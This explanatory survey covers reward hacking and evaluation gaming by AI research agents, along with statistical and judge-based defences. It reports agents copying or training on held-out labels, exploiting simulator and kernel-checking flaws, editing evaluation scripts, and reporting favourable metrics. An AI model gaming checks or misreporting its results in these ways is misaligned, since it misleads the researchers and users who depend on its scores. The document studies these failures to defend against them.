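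The larger study, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks involving tables, text and images, adapted mostly from machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt, for a total of 1,326 runs. The researchers found exploitation in 403 runs (30%), on every task and by every agent except Llama 3.3 70B. The paper's conclusion puts the number of runs with exploitation at 462, but the rates it reports for each model family fit 403. OpenAI's models exploited the labels in 61.0% of their runs and Anthropic's in 27.3%, which comes to about 388 runs. That leaves 15 for the DeepSeek and Llama models, which the paper describes as rarely exploiting the labels.

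In most of these cases the agent either copied the public labels into its predictions or trained a model on them. The OpenAI models mainly copied the labels, while the Claude models more often trained on them. Copying produces a perfect score at once, which looks suspicious. Training on the labels can raise the score more gradually, so a user who watches only the score is less likely to notice.

GPT-5.4 classified which rounds counted as exploitation, although it was also one of the agents under study. Its labels matched human labels in 197 of 214 sampled cases. It missed 15 exploits and raised two false alarms, so the true rate of exploitation is probably higher than 30%.

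More capable agents exploited more often. The rank correlation between an agent's capability and its exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. The researchers measured capability by how well an agent did on the private sets in these same runs. Exploitation can lower this measure, because an agent that reaches a perfect public score by copying often stops before it has built a good model. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1% of its runs and was only a little above the middle of the capability scale.

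With thirteen models from four families, it is also hard to separate the effect of capability from differences in how the companies train them. The correlation is good evidence that more capable agents won't stop doing this on their own, but weaker evidence that capability is the cause.

The wording of the user's messages strongly affected how often agents exploited the labels. Chen, Lau and colleagues compared several styles on three tasks with four agents, for twelve runs per style. By the fifth round, 25% of the runs with friendly messages such as "Nice improvement" had exploited the labels, compared with 75% of the runs with impatient demands for a clear jump in the score. The friendly messages also led to the best results on the private sets, although the impatient ones led to higher public scores.

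Explicitly banning use of the public labels reduced exploitation from all twelve runs to one. This suggests that many agents had used the labels because the default prompt didn't forbid it. But with a milder instruction, to treat the labels as part of a held-out test, agents still exploited them in nine of twelve runs. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels, then copied them into its submission anyway. Its public score was 1.00 and its private score was 0.01. A ban is easy to add and worth including, but one exploit in twelve runs is compatible with a true rate of more than a third. Removing the labels from the workspace is more reliable.

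An agent that can see the expected answers can raise its score by writing them into its code, even if the metric is read-only. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents in this setup on recordings of Quran recitation. One agent wrote the answers into its code in all three of its runs, and the other never did. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the difference shows that a safeguard tested with one agent may fail with another.

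### Flaws in the evaluation itself

In other cases the agent finds something in the evaluation that the evaluation's designers didn't know about. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compares several systems that use a language model to improve programs. One task, similar to the cloud-scheduling problem of Cheng and colleagues, provides more expensive machines as a fallback when the cheap ones become unavailable. A simulator replays records of when the cheap machines were available, and the score is the negative of the cost in dollars.

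During development, an agent in Borthwick and colleagues' adaptation of Karpathy's autoresearch loop found that it could get the machines' future availability from the simulator. With perfect foresight, it scored −85.4. The starting program in the final comparison scored −96.5 and the best legitimate program −87.6, so foresight saved only about $2 more. Someone who saw only the score could easily have taken it for further progress, although Borthwick and colleagues describe it as far better than any legitimate agent's. They redesigned the task so that programs could no longer access the simulator's internals.

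Neither of the other two systems in the comparison found the exploit in more than 20 preliminary runs. The researchers note that the agent that found it worked in one long session with few limits on what it could explore. After the repair, the same system won this task without the exploit, so the freedom that exposed the flaw may also have helped it find a good solution.

In a better-known case, the developers published their results before they had found the flaw. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors and do much of the arithmetic in machine learning. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported kernels up to 381 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The median speed-up over all 250 tasks was 1.34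 times. The company also released about 30,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset.

Outside analysts then failed to confirm the claimed speed-ups. Sakana AI responded with a statement, quoted in the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), acknowledging that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation, so that some kernels were never tested for correct results. Speed is a valid measure only for a kernel that computes the right result, because a program can be extremely fast if it skips part of the work.

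Sakana AI followed this with a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. The accompanying paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass the checks of KernelBench, an established benchmark, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The problem therefore also affected code from outside Sakana AI. When a few results are a hundred times better than the median, people should read the programs that produced them before announcing the results.

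Research code that scientists publish with their papers can be even easier to game, because they often didn't write it with an optimiser in mind. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a pilot study in which an agent received the paper, code and data for 12 scientific tasks and tried to improve the reported metric. It gamed the evaluation severely on five of them. In some cases it reported its model's score on a favourable part of the test set as the main result. In others it declared the official metric incorrect or devised its own way of measuring, and sometimes it altered the evaluation script.

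These failures break the requirement that people fix the metric, the data and the thresholds before the first run. Many of the repositories lacked a clear definition of the metric or a fixed split between training and test data. The agent therefore had to make choices that the scientists should have made, and could make them after seeing which gave the better score.

### Which gains come from new algorithms

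A correct score can also mislead people about what the agent discovered. Suppose an evolutionary code search finds a better way to pack circles into a square. People may conclude that it invented a new algorithm, when it only found better numbers for an algorithm it already had. This is not reward hacking, because the packing is better and only the explanation of the improvement is wrong.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues built the EvoTrace dataset to tell these explanations apart (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026). It contains every program, prompt and score from 121 runs of 100 steps each. The runs used four code search systems on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems.

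To separate new structure from better numbers, the researchers took a program from the middle of a run and left its structure unchanged. They then tuned its numerical constants with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to decide which values to try next. From this they calculated a tuning gap:

tuning gap = best score of the whole run − best score from tuning the earlier program

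A large positive gap means that the later steps of the run added something that tuning alone couldn't. A gap of zero or less means that tuning would have done at least as well. Each program got only 24 evaluations, yet the tuned program matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of the 15 cases the researchers compared. In the most extreme case, a geometry problem, the run reached 0.521 after 100 steps, while the tuned program reached 0.886.

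The search still contributed, because it produced the programs that were tuned, with whatever structure it had found by then. But on these mathematical problems, a much simpler method could have produced most of the later progress. The researchers made only fifteen comparisons and did not apply the test to the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues recommend reporting the tuned score next to the headline score. This takes 24 extra evaluations per program, which most projects can manage.

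They also found that changing numerical constants was the most common type of edit, although edits that made a program more efficient or changed its overall design were more likely to improve the score. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The number of attempts may therefore be much larger than the number of distinct ideas tried.

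The researchers also returned to 36 points where a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, and the new programs typically scored about 76% as high as the original. Much of a new best score therefore seems to be repeatable, but part of it is due to luck.

Overfitting was common on the contest problems. The search used public test cases, and the researchers then rescored 30 runs on the contests' private ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

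### Longer searches and different harnesses

Longer searches can make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of the work that became *SpecBench* (2026), compares the score an agent sees with its score on hidden real tasks. In 73.8% of the attempts to speed up GPU kernels and 46.8% of those on programming-contest problems, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The paper counts all such cases as reward hacking, including ordinary overfitting, so these rates are not directly comparable with the 30% in AgentPressureBench. The rate of reward hacking by this definition rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100.

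As a remedy, the study also tried having the agent review its own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the score. This reduced the rate for GPU kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it had no consistent effect on the contest problems and sometimes increased the rate. Self-review is therefore a poor substitute for a score that the agent can't see.

The agent software, or harness, also seems to affect whether agents game the task. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to improve published results in real research repositories, found gaming under a harness called Modular but not under one called ARG. GPT-5's success rate also rose from 9.4% to 33.9% with ARG. Agents that can make real progress may have less reason to look for shortcuts, but the study didn't test this. The researchers don't yet know which features of the harness are associated with less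 gaming, and they warn that ARG may not prevent it elsewhere.

Optimising for a score does not always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the software around a research agent and keeps the highest-scoring versions. The researchers then tested successive versions on 38 GPU-kernel cases not used in the selection. Later versions hacked less often, although the score did not measure hacking. The researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the change.

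This result may differ from the others because the searches were improving different things. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the search takes a hundred steps to improve a single program's visible score, so it has a hundred chances to hit any weakness in that score. The self-improving system selects research agents, and an agent that depends on a loophole in one task may do badly on the next. If that explanation is right, varied tasks would offer some protection, as several benchmarks did for prompt injection. But 38 cases, all from one kind of programming, are too few to rely on.

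## What happens when the same test set is scored many times

An agent that follows the rules can still report a score that is too high. A test set is a sample, so every method does slightly better or worse on it than it would in general. When an agent tries many methods and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is usually partly due to luck. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

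### The best of 150 attempts

Suppose a method would answer a share *p* of all possible questions correctly. On a random test of *n* questions, its measured accuracy varies around *p* with a standard error of

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a true accuracy of 70% and 200 test questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A single measurement is about as likely to be too low as too high. But if an agent tries *k* methods that are all equally good, the best score is on average

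expected best ≈ *p* + *z*ₖ × SE

where *z*ₖ is the average of the largest of *k* independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 150 attempts, *z*ₖ is about 2.65, so the best score lands 2.65 × 3.2, or roughly 8.6 points, too high. The agent reports nearly 79% without having improved anything.

| Equally good attempts | Average excess of the best score, 200 questions | The same with 2,000 questions |
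|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 150 | 8.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 10.5 points | 3.3 points |

The sizes in this example match those of the August 2026 study of ten alignment failures. The 8.6-point figure doesn't apply directly to that study, because its score combines several benchmarks and luck on one partly offsets luck on another.

The calculation assumes that each attempt's luck is independent of the others'. In practice an agent often changes one thing at a time, so successive methods fail on many of the same questions. If any two attempts' errors have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it falls from 8.6 to 4.3 points. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports such a correlation in a Kaggle competition, where the top 50 submissions tended to fail on the same cases and the public scores weren't inflated.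 The attempts still share some luck: if the 200 questions happen to be easy, all 150 scores are too high. But so is the starting method's score, so the measured gain stays roughly right.

Real attempts also differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the same as the noise. The best score will then be about 12 points above the average method's true accuracy, with 6 of those points coming from a better method and 6 from luck.

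Rerunning one method until it scores well exploits the noise directly. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 of them were reruns of the same model. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its ranking, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues count such reruns as cheating, but an honest search through 150 nearly identical methods would inflate the score in much the same way.

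Selection can also distort the starting point. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies loops that improve the instructions for a language model. It measures inflation as accuracy on the data used for selection minus accuracy on 600 held-out cases. The researchers compared selection sets of 16 and 256 cases, for which the standard errors at 70% accuracy are 11.5 and 2.9 points. In a follow-up, they fixed the starting instruction in advance because the one with the best held-out accuracy would probably have been lucky, making later gains look too small. Their choice was the weakest of four candidates on one of the two tasks, so they warn that the gains may look too large instead.

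### When earlier scores guide later attempts

So far, the attempts could have come from a list that someone wrote before the first run. For such a list, the probability that any of *k* scores is off by more than ε is at most 2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*), so the largest error grows only with √(log *k* / *n*).

An agent uses each score to decide what to try next instead of working from a fixed list, which is called adaptive reuse of the test set. Every score carries some information about the correct answers in the test set, so the next method depends partly on those answers. The test set is then no longer independent of the method, and the guarantee fails because it requires that independence.

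*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing a test set can inflate a score, even without any bad intent. In the paper's simulation, an analyst has 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 reserved for checking, called the holdout set. Each case has 10,000 variables and a label, all random, so no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst looks for variables that correlate with the label in the training data and keeps those that show the same correlation in the holdout set. A simple classifier built from 500 of them scores over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on fresh data.

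The standard error here is only half a point. Even the luckiest of a million independent classifiers would typically gain less than 3 points, so picking the best of many classifiers can't explain a 13-point error. Each check revealed a little about the holdout labels, and the classifier combined the information from 500 checks. The mistake is easy to overlook because checking each variable on held-out data looks like good practice. Cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and checking, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have chosen the variables and judged the classifier on the same cases.

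In the worst case, the error under adaptive reuse grows with √(*k* / *n*) instead of √(log *k* / *n*). Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts then multiplies the error by 10, compared with about 1.4 for a fixed list. Blum and Hardt simulated a participant who knew nothing about the task and used only the returned scores. The participant's apparent performance kept improving with more submissions on the 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard, but stayed at chance on 8,000 other labels. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) extends the idea to searches by language models, where overfitting produces program code that suits the particular test.

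Leakage depends on how much each reply reveals. A score on 200 questions can take 201 values, so an exact score carries at most 7.7 bits of information. Over 150 scores, that adds up to as much as 1,150 bits, while the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions can be written down in 200 bits. Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points leaves 21 possible values and lowers the maximum to about 660 bits. A reply that gives only whether the method is a new best carries at most one bit. Real scores carry less than these maximums because they cluster around a few values.

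Rounding also hides small changes, so correcting a single answer usually leaves the reported score the same. However, Blum and Hardt show that scores accurate to within about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions, still reveal enough for their simulated participant to succeed. That margin is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions and 7 for 200. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places at the time, which gave no real protection, and even whole percentages are too precise for a test of 200 questions.

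### The Ladder: reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds a new score unless it is clearly better than the best so far. For accuracy it works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a margin η, for example 2 points.
2. The scorer computes the accuracy of each submission on the hidden data.
3. If the accuracy exceeds the best reported score by more than η, the scorer rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best.
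4. Otherwise the scorer repeats the old best score.

Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a margin of 2 points allows only about 50 new scores, however many submissions the agent makes. Every other reply repeats a score the agent already has. This limits how many different sequences of replies are possible, and therefore how many different methods the agent could submit in response. The guarantee for fixed lists then applies to all of those methods together.

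With a suitable margin, the reported best score is with high probability within a constant times (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the best method so far. The number of submissions *k* appears only inside the logarithm. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as much test data, compared with four times for a test used once. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k* / *n*).

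The theorem covers even the worst possible participant, so its error bound is loose. With 10,000 test questions and 150 submissions, it can't guarantee an error below 15 points, whatever the margin. A hundred times as many submissions would raise that figure by only two or three points. With 200 questions the theorem is of no practical use, although the mechanism may still work much better than the theorem guarantees.

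The drawback is that the search loses information about small improvements. With a margin of 3 points, a change that helps by 1 point gets the same reply as one that does nothing. An agent that improves a method through many small steps may therefore give up on a good direction.

Blum and Hardt reduce this problem in a second version that needs no fixed margin. It compares the new submission with the best one so far, question by question, and requires the improvement to exceed one standard error of their difference. Suppose that on 20 of 200 questions, one method is right and the other is wrong. The new method then has to be right on at least 13 of those 20. If there are 80 such questions, it has to be right on at least 45. The required gain is thus only 3 percentage points when the methods are similar, and 5 when they are very different. This version has no proof, and Blum and Hardt describe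 its test as mainly heuristic, because the submissions depend on earlier replies and nothing corrects for the large number of comparisons.

They replayed 1,785 real submissions from 200 Kaggle teams through this version, and the rankings hardly changed. The competition showed little overfitting to begin with, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but not evidence that it prevents overfitting. Their simulated participant does provide such evidence, because the Ladder's error against it stayed within the range expected from chance.

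*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests an even stricter version with research agents based on Claude. The agents learned only whether each model they submitted improved on the best so far, not by how much. The eight datasets covered classification of tables and images, language modelling, image-generating diffusion models and reward models. On the classification tasks, the researchers could calculate confidence intervals that remain valid for all the selected models at once, despite the adaptive search. The intervals were narrow enough to separate the best models from earlier ones, so the agents had made real progress on one bit of feedback per attempt. The same agents could be made to overfit when they had access to the validation data, so restricting the feedback does not help if an agent can read the data directly.

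Parallel agents weaken the protection if each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for error ε grows roughly with *M* / ε³, where *M* is the number of accounts a participant controls. Nine cooperating agents with separate best scores would need about nine times as much data as one agent. Keeping one best score for the whole team avoids this.

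### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues start from the observation that a holdout set reveals little if it only confirms what the agent already believes. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, gives the agent full access to the training data, but answers questions about the holdout set as follows:

1. The organiser sets a threshold *T*, such as 1 point, and a budget *B* for the number of times the agent may overfit.
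2. For each submission, the algorithm computes the score on the training data and on the holdout set.
3. If the two scores differ by less than *T*, after the algorithm adds some random noise to the threshold, it returns the training score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

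In step 3 the agent learns only that its training score holds up. In step 4 it learns something about the holdout set, but the noise hides the contribution of any single case. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member.

Suppose the organiser wants all answers to *m* queries to be within τ of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − β. The number of holdout cases must then be at least of the order of

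*n* ≈ (ln(*m*/β) / τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* × ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}

The first factor is what a fixed list of *m* methods would need, so for a given budget the achievable error still shrinks with 1/√*n*. The second factor is the increase due to adaptive reuse, which depends mainly on how often the agent overfits. The number of queries can grow exponentially with *n*, but, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also stresses, the number of overfitted queries can grow only about as fast as *n*².

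The formula hides very large constants. For 150 queries, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem as stated requires about 58 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use. In one experiment they used much less noise than the proof requires, and the algorithm still prevented the false 63% score with 10,000 holdout cases. In a second experiment, where 20 variables actually predicted the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using the algorithm.

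In its basic form, Thresholdout would work poorly for many machine-learning agents. A large neural network can memorise its training data, so its training score may be near 100% while its holdout score is 80%. Every query would then count as overfitting, and the budget would soon run out. The proof holds whatever the source of the first estimate, so a harness could use the score on an ordinary validation set and consult the protected holdout set only to check it. The agent would then get useful feedback until its validation score drifted away from the holdout score. When the budget ran out, the search would have to stop or someone would have to collect new data.

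For most projects, the Ladder seems the better choice of the two. It needs no budget and no added noise, and Bertran and colleagues have shown that agents can work with an even stricter form of it.

### Caps, seeds and fresh samples

The simplest restriction is a cap on submissions. It does little against plain luck, since reducing 150 equally good attempts to 10 lowers the excess only from 8.6 to 5.0 points. It does more against leakage, which can grow with √*k*. However, in the weak-to-strong experiment of Wen and colleagues, only a cap of about ten submissions suppressed the gaming.

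Averaging each method's score over five seeds reduces the variation from training by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but all five models face the same 200 questions. If a method happens to suit those questions, its score will stay inflated however many seeds are used, and correcting that requires a larger or fresh test set. Seeds are most useful after the search, when someone retrains the winner with new seeds and reports only the new results, so that lucky training runs from the search don't count towards the final figure.

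In every round, Borthwick and colleagues have three candidate programs compete on 20 new, randomly drawn training examples, and the winners gain rating points as in chess. With so few examples, a program that is truly 1 percentage point better than the other two wins only about 45% of the rounds, compared with 33% by chance. But a program that was lucky in one round faces different examples in the next, so luck is less likely to accumulate.

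With a total of 1,500 evaluations, Borthwick and colleagues' system runs about 21 rounds, while a system that checks each serious candidate on 100 to 200 validation examples gets through only about 7 to 13 candidates. They also found that the two systems they compared it with did better with smaller validation sets when evaluations were limited. A search can evidently tolerate noisy scores as long as nobody reports them as the result, and Borthwick and colleagues measure the final program on a separate test set.

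### When a held-out test becomes a validation set

Data serves as a validation set when people use it to choose a method, and as a final test when they use it to measure the method already chosen. Hiding the data from the agent is necessary for a final test but not sufficient, because researchers can also use the scores to choose a method.

*MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, separates selection from final scoring. The agent may change its code many times, and the harness saves a copy after each change. At the end, the harness selects the copy with the best score on the development data and runs it on the test data. Chance can still affect the final score, but the search does not bias it upward.

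With this separation, misleading validation scores can lead an agent to choose a worse submission. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions, in which choosing each run's final submission by its test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had often produced a better submission than the one they chose. Part of the difference is probably luck, since picking by test score also favors submissions that happen to suit the test set. *AIRA_2* attributes the difference to gaming of self-reported scores and to the use of one validation set for both the search and the final choice. A second validation set, kept out of the search, would help with the reuse problem without using the test set for selection.

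The August study used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods went on to the Petri audit. Chen and colleagues state that this made the benchmark "a validation set for that choice", which left Petri as the final test.

The bias from that choice is probably small. With three equally good methods and a 200-case benchmark, the expected excess is about 2.7 points. The hidden benchmark was still a proper test for the finding that the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten failures, because that method had already been chosen on its hill-climbing scores rather than its hidden score. Since the same data can be a final test for one result and a validation set for another, a report should state how the data was used for each figure.

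Final tests can also come from other tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* selected agents on one benchmark and then compared four of them on others, including weather forecasting and programming contests, under a fixed protocol for each comparison. This protects against both lucky scores and methods that merely suit the original benchmark, since such methods are unlikely to do well on the others.

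In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time aiming to raise the model's score on the Petri audit itself. The best accepted method reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% is the best of many attempts on the same audit, so the true gap may be wider than 7 points. Measuring it fairly would require an audit that was not used in the search.

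## Research that no fixed metric can grade

The Ladder, fresh test sets and final audits all protect an already defined score, but much research has no such score. A program can compute whether a classifier's AUC rose by 0.05, but not whether the question was worth asking, whether someone had already answered it, or whether the agent's explanation of the gain is right. If trust required an objective metric, people could rely on agents for little besides tuning and formal proofs. The alternative is to replace the metric with a judge, usually another language model, and measure how reliable its verdicts are.

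### What a score leaves out

Suppose the agent raised the AUC by adding an input variable, and its explanation is that the variable captures a physical property of the signal. The variable might instead identify the detector that took the measurement, which would also raise the AUC if one detector happened to record most of the signals. The AUC is the same under both explanations, even on held-out data, if those data come from the same detectors. Telling the explanations apart requires an experiment for which they predict different results, such as a run on a new detector.

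Novelty is hard to compute because it depends on everything other people have published. Ding and colleagues found that only about nine (38%) of the 24 runnable research systems they examined had a reported method for checking it. The figure is approximate, because their two coders agreed less often on this item than on whether a system's code had been released. Reporting a method is also a low standard, because nobody outside the project has to confirm the result. Ding and colleagues also found that, among systems that run the whole research loop themselves, none of those built on language models had an externally validated check inside the loop.

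Whether an experiment counts as new can depend heavily on which evaluator checks it. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had two language models search the literature for earlier versions of 415 proposed experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 found equivalent or closely related work for 28 of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 117. A project that used only Claude would have called 93% of its experiments new, compared with 72% for one that used only GPT.

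People also struggle with such judgements. Kanke's review of earlier work describes a blind comparison in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

### The hard-to-supervise argument

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, apply this problem to research on whether advanced AI systems are safe. Their argument doesn't assume that any agent is sabotaging the work:

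1. Automated alignment research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly working against its developers.
2. That estimate depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is to decide what a measurable result implies about a property that nobody can measure directly.
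3. Training agents on human approval doesn't solve this, because on these tasks approval doesn't indicate that an answer is correct.
4. Errors therefore survive in individual results, or enter when someone combines the results, and the final assessment can be convincing and wrong.

Adding reviewers doesn't help catch errors that all of them systematically miss. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors at random, three independent reviewers together miss only 0.1%, but if all three have the same blind spot, they still miss 10%.

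For some questions, the decisive test would be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that alignment research may lack tasks where it is safe to get feedback from real outcomes. For example, it would be unsafe to test whether a system abuses power by giving it a great deal of power.

The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about part of the field, arguing that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Anthropic makes a similar distinction to justify the choice of problem in its August study, which scored methods with benchmarks rather than fallible human judgement. This answers the argument where research resembles those ten alignment failures, but the argument is mainly about research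 that doesn't.

Another reply is to split a hard problem into parts that people or programs can grade. Bowkis and colleagues list this as a possible remedy, along with training agents on easier tasks and relying on the skills to carry over, and they regard both as open research problems. Splitting clearly helps with questions such as whether the code ran, whether a cited paper exists and whether the figures in the text match the output. Someone still has to decide whether the parts together support the conclusion, and one of the errors described in step 4 occurs in that decision.

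A judge can be trusted without an objective metric, although having one makes trust easier to establish. Someone must be able to compare the judge's verdicts with a better source of truth, at least on a sample. For a replicated experiment, that source can be the original result and a panel of experts. There may be no such source when the question is whether a system more capable than its evaluators is safe.

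### How a model-based judge works

A model-based judge is a language model that grades work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Its prompt contains the rubric and the evidence, and a fixed rule combines the grades into one score. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built such a judge for Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, an agent has one hour on one-seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce a figure that the researchers have removed from its copy of the paper. The original experiment is usually too large for this budget, so the agent has to design a smaller version, and no program can determine whether that version is a fair test of the paper's claim.

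The grading works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for the task. It doesn't see the original figure, so that the rubric reflects the claim rather than details such as the range of the axes.
2. The agent attempts the replication without seeing the rubric.
3. The judge, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding software Codex, receives the rubric, the original figure, the agent's code and its trace. It has ten minutes to inspect them and can rerun the code.
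4. It gives a grade from 0 to 1 for each of five criteria: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithful implementation, good use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity.
5. The score is the average of the five grades.

As with any arithmetic mean, high grades on some criteria can offset a failure on another. An attempt with 0.9 on four criteria and 0 for integrity still scores 0.72. A judge that detects cheating would probably lower the other grades too, but requiring a minimum grade for integrity would be safer.

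### Noise, agreement and optimisation

The same judge can grade the same work differently on a second reading. When it grades several attempts at a task, part of the spread in scores comes from real differences and part from this noise. With *m* gradings per attempt, the share due to noise is

noise share = (*v* / *m*) / (*s* + *v* / *m*)

where *v* is the variance between repeated gradings of one attempt and *s* is the variance of the attempts' true scores. If the two are equal, noise makes up 50% of the spread with one grading and 25% with three. Falck and colleagues compared their judge with a simpler one that used the same prompt for every task. The simpler judge needed eight gradings to reach the noise share that the rubric judge reached with three, so its noise was about 2.7 times as large relative to the real differences.

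Repeated grading doesn't remove a bias that affects every grading. To look for one, the researchers asked people with research training to rank six attempts at a task, without telling them which model had made which. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, which gives the last column:

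| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two gradings | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge, two gradings | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge agrees with itself much more than with people, so its consistency is not evidence that it is right. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50% (*p* = 0.109). These results probably understate the judge's quality, because the researchers chose the ten tasks for the judges' disagreement on them. Even so, the abstract's claim that the judge "agrees with human assessment" is too strong for this evidence.

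Resistance to optimisation is harder to measure. Falck and colleagues used the judge's scores to train Faraday, a relatively small model that directs Codex. According to the same judge, Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the 68 test tasks. Even on new papers, these are in one respect hill-climbing scores, because Faraday was trained to raise this judge's scores.

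A second study with people gives some independent support. It covered only comparisons in which the judge had placed Faraday at least 0.2 points ahead of both rivals. People also ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 (71%), compared with the third expected by chance. They usually agreed with the judge when it clearly favored Faraday, but the study can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

Claude Opus 4.8 also tried to improve Codex by revising its prompt over 24 rounds, reading earlier attempts and the judge's feedback, but the score hardly rose. This is mildly reassuring, because the search would have had a good chance of finding simple instructions that fool the judge if they existed. However, training changes the model itself and can exploit weaknesses that are hard to put into a prompt. Falck and colleagues suggest that judging whole attempts afterwards may be harder to game than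 a fixed test, but leave the question open.

The clearest sign of gaming would be a judge's score that keeps rising during training while blind human rankings stop improving. The first human study included attempts from four stages of Faraday's training, so its rankings could be used to check for this. In the individual grades, Faraday did better than Claude on resemblance to the figure and support for the claim, but about the same on faithful implementation. Faraday may have run more thorough experiments, or it may have been better at making convincing figures.

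### A judge that changes during the search

A fixed judge gives an agent plenty of time to learn its weaknesses. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore improve the judge and the agents together. Their system searches through versions of its own software and divides the search into epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen judge grades all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival judges and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For paper reviewing, these are past decisions to accept or reject papers.
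3. At the end of the epoch, the judge with the best record on the anchor takes over. In a tie, the old one stays.
4. The system deletes all scores that depended on the old judge and regrades earlier agents when it needs them.

The system compares cautious estimates of the judges' accuracy so that a few lucky verdicts are not enough to replace a judge. Each estimate is a low percentile, such as the 5th, of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, where *S* is the number of successes and *F* the number of failures. A judge with 8 correct verdicts out of 10 gets 0.53, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73.

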